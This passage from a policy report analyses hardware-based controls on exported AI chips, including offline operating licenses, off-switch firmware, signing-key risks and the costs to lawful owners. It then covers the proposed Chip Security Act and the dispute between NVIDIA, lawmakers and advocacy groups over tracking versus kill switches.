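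Chip makers may need a commercial reason to add licensing. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes giving them one through export rules. Companies in certain countries could import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without an individual export license if the chips had approved security features, but only 200 if they didn't. Features that limit a chip's performance, such as renewable licenses, could count toward approval only after 10 months. Burga preferred this to requiring the features on every exported chip, because many of the features still need research to make them effective without harming performance or raising costs too much.

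### An owner with the chip in hand

The owner of a closed cluster physically possesses the chips and can take as much time as needed to look for a way around the restrictions. According to CNAS, the security features on NVIDIA's current GPUs are probably not strong enough to stop such an owner. Petrie conceded this about his firmware design, but argued that an attack might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

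Petrie's off-switch design tries to make an attack harder to repeat across chips. In ordinary computer security, an attacker has to succeed only once. Here, the attacker would have to defeat most of a chip's thousands of independent blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and then do the same to the next chip. Petrie wanted the design to stop a secret project with a $1 billion budget from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. He treated a government attacking the chips openly as a harder test.

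The kind of attacker a designer should expect depends on where the cluster is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes attackers who spend little and fear being caught, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and don't mind being discovered. A company diverting chips in Malaysia would want to stay hidden, because it could lose its suppliers and face prosecution. An owner in China, where buying and repairing restricted chips is legal, would have less to fear from discovery. Inspections for signs of tampering might deter the company in Malaysia but would do little in China, where American inspectors are unlikely to get in.

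Burga advises against selling even certified chips to China or Russia, since a determined government might bypass their protections. Petrie had been more hopeful in 2024, suggesting that licensing might let manufacturers sell to some customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Burga's position is safer because nobody has tested these protections on an AI chip. If they failed after such a sale, the buyer would have unrestricted chips that the old export rules would have blocked.

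Hendrycks and colleagues want firmware to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, with export controls still in place. They do not expect it to be perfectly secure. By that standard, licensing would help if unlocking a chip cost more than the chip was worth to a smuggler, even if a few laboratories could unlock one.

### Stolen keys and failed issuers

A license system also depends on the issuer's private key. A thief who copied the key could make unlimited licenses for every chip that accepted it. If the issuer lost the key and all its backups, lawful chips would stop as their licenses ran out, and nobody could restart them.

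In the 2024 design, the public key is in the firmware, so the manufacturer could replace it in an update if the signing key were stolen. But a diverted chip's owner who had licenses made with the stolen key would keep the old firmware. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit and cannot change. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key doesn't unlock them all, and keeping encrypted backups in several places.

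The issuer could also divide the power to sign among several organizations. Suppose there are three, and each has a 1% chance in a given year of having its key stolen and a 1% chance of being unable to sign when needed. If these events are independent, the risks depend on how many signatures a license needs:

| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can make licenses | Chance that lawful owners can't get them |
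|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring signatures from two of the three organizations greatly reduces both risks, and in 2024 Petrie mentioned a two-thirds rule as one option. The real risks might be higher because the organizations could use the same faulty software or suffer the same cyberattack. They might also disagree about which owners deserve a license. If the three were governments, any one of them could keep a chip running under a one-signature rule, or shut it off by refusing to sign under a three-signature rule.

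Petrie argued that chip makers shouldn't decide who gets licenses, since they might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. The makers could still deliver licenses from their own servers after a regulator had signed them. However, a thief who stole a maker's own signing key could still sign firmware that ignored licenses.

### The cost to lawful owners

Offline licensing would most burden lawful owners with air-gapped clusters. A connected data center could automate its renewals, and Petrie pointed out that most AI chips belong to large companies that could handle the paperwork. An air-gapped site would have to move data across the gap for every renewal.

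In the off-switch design, data would also have to leave the site. Each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per renewal, so a cluster of 10,000 chips would send about 100 megabytes. Good encryption makes data look random too, so a guard inspecting the file could not tell whether someone had hidden company secrets in it. Petrie acknowledges this concern, and his firmware design avoids it because the operator only has to send out a list of identity numbers, which the regulator can check against its records.

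Power cuts would be more disruptive than routine renewals. If a power cut reset every block's allowance to zero, the whole cluster would stay idle until someone carried out new random numbers and brought back the licenses. If that took six hours and happened once a month, the site would lose 72 hours of computing a year, or about 0.8%. A hospital or power grid operator that needed its AI system during that time might care more about the six hours than the yearly average.

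The security features could also cause failures. A flaw in the blocks could stop lawful chips, and in a cluster of thousands, even rare false alarms from a tamper detector could keep interrupting a training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds that sealed enclosures might prevent lawful owners from doing their own repairs. The enclosures would also make work harder for the repair shops in Shenzhen, which would put some pressure on closed clusters.

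Petrie's main reply is to make each license last several days, to give the issuer time to fix a broken connection or send licenses by satellite or courier. That helps with a lost connection, but not with a power cut that erases the allowance. Some sites could install backup power for the chips, or the issuer could let unlicensed chips run slowly, as in the RAND version.

CNAS also addresses the fear that a government could remotely shut down a customer's chips at will. It says that offline licensing need not allow this, and it does not recommend such a power. A customer with a 30-day license would know how much use remained, and the issuer could not cancel the license early. But shorter licenses give less protection. A one-day license would limit 10,000 diverted H100s to 3.5 × 10^23 operations, but if renewal were refused, a lawful owner would have at most a day before the chips stopped.

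## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over disabling chips

In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters of AI chips show that nobody has diverted the chips. The bill would not require a chip to stop working when someone moves it to the wrong country, though some researchers want chips that do. NVIDIA opposes any kill switch, and so do some of the groups campaigning for the bill.

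### What exporters would have to do

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House in May 2025. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is a revised version that he offered in June 2026 as an addition to the House's annual defense bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-center AI chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another country that Commerce names.

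Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The options are:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, usually from a US company that keeps continuous control of them, including their repair and disposal
- ping checks, which time a chip's reply to a trusted server
- any other method that Commerce considers convincing evidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

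The "attestations" in the bill's second option are statements from companies, not the signed reports that chips produce. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and buyers.

The first two options suit air-gapped data centers because neither needs a network connection. The owner of an offline cluster in Johor could let auditors in to count its chips. But the auditors would visit only the approved site. If the chips were in Shenzhen, the auditors would find empty racks in Johor and no sign of where to look for them.

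In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner who knows the date can prepare. DeepSeek's reported suppliers got past inspections in a similar way. If audits took place every six months, a front company could ship its chips away the day after one audit and have nearly six months to order more before the next.

### What Commerce would learn

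The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would have required companies to tell BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, and to report evidence of tampering. Before the vote, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors tighter export controls, listed mandatory reporting of possible diversion among the bill's main features.

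The June version weakened this by providing only that the final rule "may include" such a reporting requirement, so Commerce could leave it out. That would be a serious gap, because the bill's main use against a closed cluster is to alert someone that chips are missing. An exporter could then notice that 50 chips in Malaysia had stopped responding and have no duty under this law to report it.

Commerce could also keep a record of where each covered chip is and who uses it, and could require sellers and distributors to supply the information. Huizenga leaves this optional, while Rehman wants it to be compulsory. A record of individual chips would help anyone who wanted to revoke their certificates, since it could supply the identities that court files and published model weights lack.

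The requirements don't apply to chips in the United States, but some smuggling starts with a domestic sale, as in the Hao Global case. Someone who then smuggles the chips out of the country would break the new rule along with the old ones, but wouldn't arrange audits or ping checks. NVIDIA could close part of the gap by putting the same firmware on every chip it sells, though the bill wouldn't require this.

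The cost to companies looks modest. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) says the bill would impose a mandate on private companies but estimates that the cost would fall below the threshold in the federal law on such mandates. The bill also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they put American chip makers at too great a disadvantage, but Commerce must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

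### What the kill-switch clause means

Under a clause near the end of Huizenga's text, nothing in the law directs Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The clause's examples include kill switches, which let someone disable a chip, usually remotely, and geofencing, which makes a chip work only inside an approved area. The wording is broad enough to cover the operating licenses that Petrie and CNAS proposed, and probably mechanisms that only slow a chip down.

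The bill's clause on kill switches says only that the law doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill, overstates this when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A neighboring clause preserves the department's enforcement powers under other laws. The department might therefore be able to demand on-chip limits as a condition of an individual export license, although a company challenging the condition could argue that Congress had chosen not to require such limits.

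The bill would also require Commerce to assess stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips. An operating license could be one of them. But if Commerce turned the results into a requirement under this law, the kill-switch clause would still apply.

The law would therefore help find missing chips but leave them running. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents this as an advantage, saying that a chip with location checks would process AI workloads exactly as before if someone moved it. This is meant to reassure lawful owners, but it is also true for smugglers. Suppose a company moves 1,000 chips from Johor to a closed cluster in Shenzhen. The chips stop answering pings, the exporter notices, and BIS may open an investigation. The company in Johor could lose its suppliers or face prosecution, but the training run in Shenzhen would continue.

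Congress could add certificate revocation to the bill without conflicting with the clause, but that would not stop the training run either.

### Status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to the legislative tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). In July, news reports reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) said the Senate's defense bill would include the act and two other bills. Banks, an Indiana Republican, is a sponsor of one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

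The annual defense bill is a good way to pass the chip measures because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last congressional leaders needed. They expected to release the combined bill within days.

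Two days later, McGuire (2026) wrote in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Congress was likely to pass all three measures by the end of the year. The Chip Security Act is not yet law, and its final wording could differ from the June version, including on whether companies must report missing chips.

The table shows when the bill's provisions would take effect if the June deadlines survived and the president signed it at the end of 2026.

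| Step | Deadline after enactment | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and requires mechanisms | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | Up to 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

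Rehman notes that the original bill gave Commerce only 180 days to require the first mechanisms, and suspects that the chip industry won the extra time. The delay matters because the market is growing fast. If the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every 10 months, as research cited by Petrie suggests, it would grow 2.3-fold in the first year. About 57% of NVIDIA's computing power in December 2027 would then come from chips added that year, before any exporter had to track them.

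### The case for chips that stop

The case for on-chip limits is that the chip is always present in a closed cluster, even though inspectors, customers and NVIDIA's support staff may all be absent. Petrie's off-switches and CNAS's operating licenses both rely on the chip's presence.

A version of the idea was part of the debate in Congress from the start. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who worked on the House bill with Huizenga, told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted rules to track chips and to prevent them from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. The bill that followed included tracking but not the startup restriction.

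Foster's second idea would have been much more useful against a closed cluster because, like an operating license, it would not depend on a relying party. But tracking was closer to being ready, and colleagues whose constituents work for chip companies were probably more likely to support it.

### NVIDIA's objection to kill switches

In an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, NVIDIA argued that building a kill switch or a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) into a chip creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Hospitals and other essential services run on the same chips, so one stolen secret could do damage far beyond the clusters the switch was meant for.

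Reber's main precedent was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device from the 1990s with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it after a backlash. He also addressed the comparison with phones, which owners can find or wipe remotely. He considered those features acceptable because the user controls them.

The security argument against a switch that disables chips by remote command is strong. Anyone who stole the means to use it could shut down chips in any connected data center. The switch would also be nearly useless against a closed cluster, because the owner would block the command. Most of the risk would therefore fall on lawful owners, not on the owners of diverted chips.

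A chip with an expiring operating license has no way to receive an "off" command, so an attacker cannot disable it by sending one. Reber's concern about single points of failure still applies, since an attack on the issuer could prevent lawful owners from renewing. If their licenses were long enough, owners would usually have days to respond, whereas a remote command could disable chips at once.

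The harder disagreement is about who controls the feature. Under Reber's test, a security feature is acceptable if the user can turn it off, but the user of a diverted chip would do so. No mechanism can pass that test and also stop a chip in a closed cluster, so NVIDIA's position rules out any on-chip enforcement that the owner can't remove, however well designed.

### The Chinese regulator's summons

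China's reaction in 2025 gave NVIDIA a commercial reason to be careful. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that the technology to track and remotely shut down NVIDIA's chips was mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors and published Reber's post a few days later.

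The regulator published no technical evidence, but Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20, so a proposal that Congress had not passed was already complicating lawful sales. Beijing objected again in July 2026, when the Senate added the three chip measures to its defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

If the suggestion of a kill switch can cause this much trouble, a real one might drive customers in other countries to Chinese suppliers. The risk is greatest with lawful buyers who have alternatives, such as a Malaysian cloud company that could order from Huawei. A government planning a national data center might also hesitate to depend on chips that Washington could refuse to renew.

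However, rumors of a backdoor apparently haven't deterred buyers of diverted chips, since the price in Moonshot's disputed rental deal was still far above the American rate a year after the summons. An operating license that could actually stop a chip would give these buyers more reason to hesitate, because they would be paying a premium for something that might work for only a few days. If they bought Huawei chips instead, the license would have worked as intended for NVIDIA's chips, but Huawei would also have gained customers.

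### Trade groups and the cost of tracking

Some companies and trade groups object even to tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, the month the committee voted on it. In an earlier letter, to which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund responded, technology and semiconductor trade associations argued that location verification was untested and that Congress should not require it until it had been validated at global scale. They added that many data centers are air-gapped. Two other groups, representing the information technology and software industries, worried that tracking would make American companies less competitive.

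The air-gap objection is weak against the June version, which accepts on-site audits. The objection about testing is stronger, because no one has run ping checks on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners were trying to fool the checks. However, Congress could not get results from a global trial until someone had deployed the system globally.

NVIDIA has been less doubtful about tracking in private. Foster said the company told him the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, in an account that MIT Technology Review published and Newsroom America summarized in November 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and mentions working prototypes on H100s. This doesn't show that disabling chips is feasible, because Foster's account covers only tracking, and a server that times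 a chip's reply is much simpler than a chip that has to withstand tampering by its owner.

The industry is also divided. In June 2026 a group of companies wrote a letter supporting the bill and rejecting the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Supporters expect tracking to make it safer to sell to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. Huizenga's text gives them some grounds, since Commerce's first report could recommend looser export rules for chips with approved mechanisms.

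### Tracking without disabling

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports location checks and opposes kill switches, backdoors and spyware. It wants the chip's owner to control the checking software, and the companies to hold the location data and notify the government only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, also backs the Chip Security Act. In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* (July 2026), Rocco welcomed the three measures the group favors and described the bill as a way to detect smuggling.

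This position let the bill's supporters answer NVIDIA's security objections without defending an off-switch, which may help explain the unanimous committee vote. It also avoids shutting down lawful clusters when a license is late.

Tracking's value against a closed cluster depends on stopping chips before they arrive. It can expose a front company after its first shipment disappears, so that NVIDIA and the server makers refuse the second. If a smuggler planned ten shipments of 1,000 chips and lost its suppliers after two, the cluster would have 2,000 chips instead of 10,000, without anyone having to disable a chip. But the smuggler might set up another front company, and the first 2,000 chips would keep running.

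The Center for AI Safety Action Fund predicts that China would lose its smuggling pipeline under the bill. That seems too optimistic, because a smuggler could avoid the system by buying chips inside the United States, or could accept losing a front company after each large order. The bill would make diversion harder, but how much harder depends on how quickly companies report missing chips and how often BIS follows up. The June version leaves both largely to Commerce.

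### What Huang and the senators proposed

Jensen Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 did little to settle the dispute over disabling chips. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" and locked. Export restrictions can block future shipments, but they do nothing about chips that have already reached China.

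Huang offered changes within NVIDIA, including a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. He also pointed to Fleet Intelligence, the company's tracking software. His written statement included no proposal for disabling diverted chips.

According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang conceded that not all customers or countries would accept Fleet Intelligence. He believed chips were being diverted further down the supply chain, after computer makers had put them into servers. When Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that their users were "not my customers" and that knowing the end users was a real problem.

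This is a fair description of NVIDIA's difficulty, but it is also a reason to give the job to a regulator with more authority, which would want to check the customers who refuse voluntary tracking. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce could require those customers to accept checks as a condition of export and demand the names of end users from everyone who handles the chips.

Much of the hearing was about who knew what. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas of NVIDIA's board members, and the committee authorized one for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he didn't appear voluntarily on December 17. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or NVIDIA.

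McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the most important task of the hearings was to find out how many chips had gone to China, and he thought Huang could not or would not say. He wants investigators to work with NVIDIA and all its customers to establish how many chips went to each data center. He also sees the affair as a warning against leaving export enforcement to private companies. The warning also applies to the parts of the Chip Security Act that place more trust in companies, especially if companies don't have to report chips they find missing.

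McGuire welcomed a November 2026 rule that requires licenses for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. He also identified a remaining loophole that allows companies to sell AI chips to Chinese firms in the United States without a license. One such firm, Aivres, was a main supplier to Megaspeed. The Chip Security Act would leave those sales untracked because it exempts chips in the United States.

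### What each policy would do to a diverted chip

The policies differ very little for a chip already in a closed cluster, but more for one exported in 2027 and later diverted.

| Policy | Chip already in a closed cluster | Chip exported in 2027 and then diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tracking, as NVIDIA prefers | Keeps running | Keeps running, though NVIDIA may notice if the first buyer used the software |
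| Chip Security Act | Keeps running | Keeps running, and may have no required tracking if exported before the final rule |
| Remote kill switch | Keeps running, because it has no such switch | Stops only if the command arrives before the owner cuts the connection |
| Expiring operating license | Keeps running, because its firmware has no license check | Stops when its licenses run out, if a secure design is ready in time |

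The Chip Security Act might still help with the chips in the first column. Huizenga's text would let Commerce verify the ownership and location of chips that someone "has" exported, which seems to include those that left before the law passed. Commerce could then ask server makers and distributors for old shipping records and compile a list of missing chips. Owners of clusters in China would be much less likely to agree to an inspection of their chips.

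A firmware license is the only measure in the table that would reliably stop a closed cluster of chips exported in 2027, but it is also the least likely to exist by then. Even if NVIDIA began work in January and met Petrie's 12-month estimate, most of the chips exported that year would probably ship without it. Congress could shorten the delay for later chips by funding prototypes and independent attacks on them now, without yet deciding whether to make licensing compulsory.
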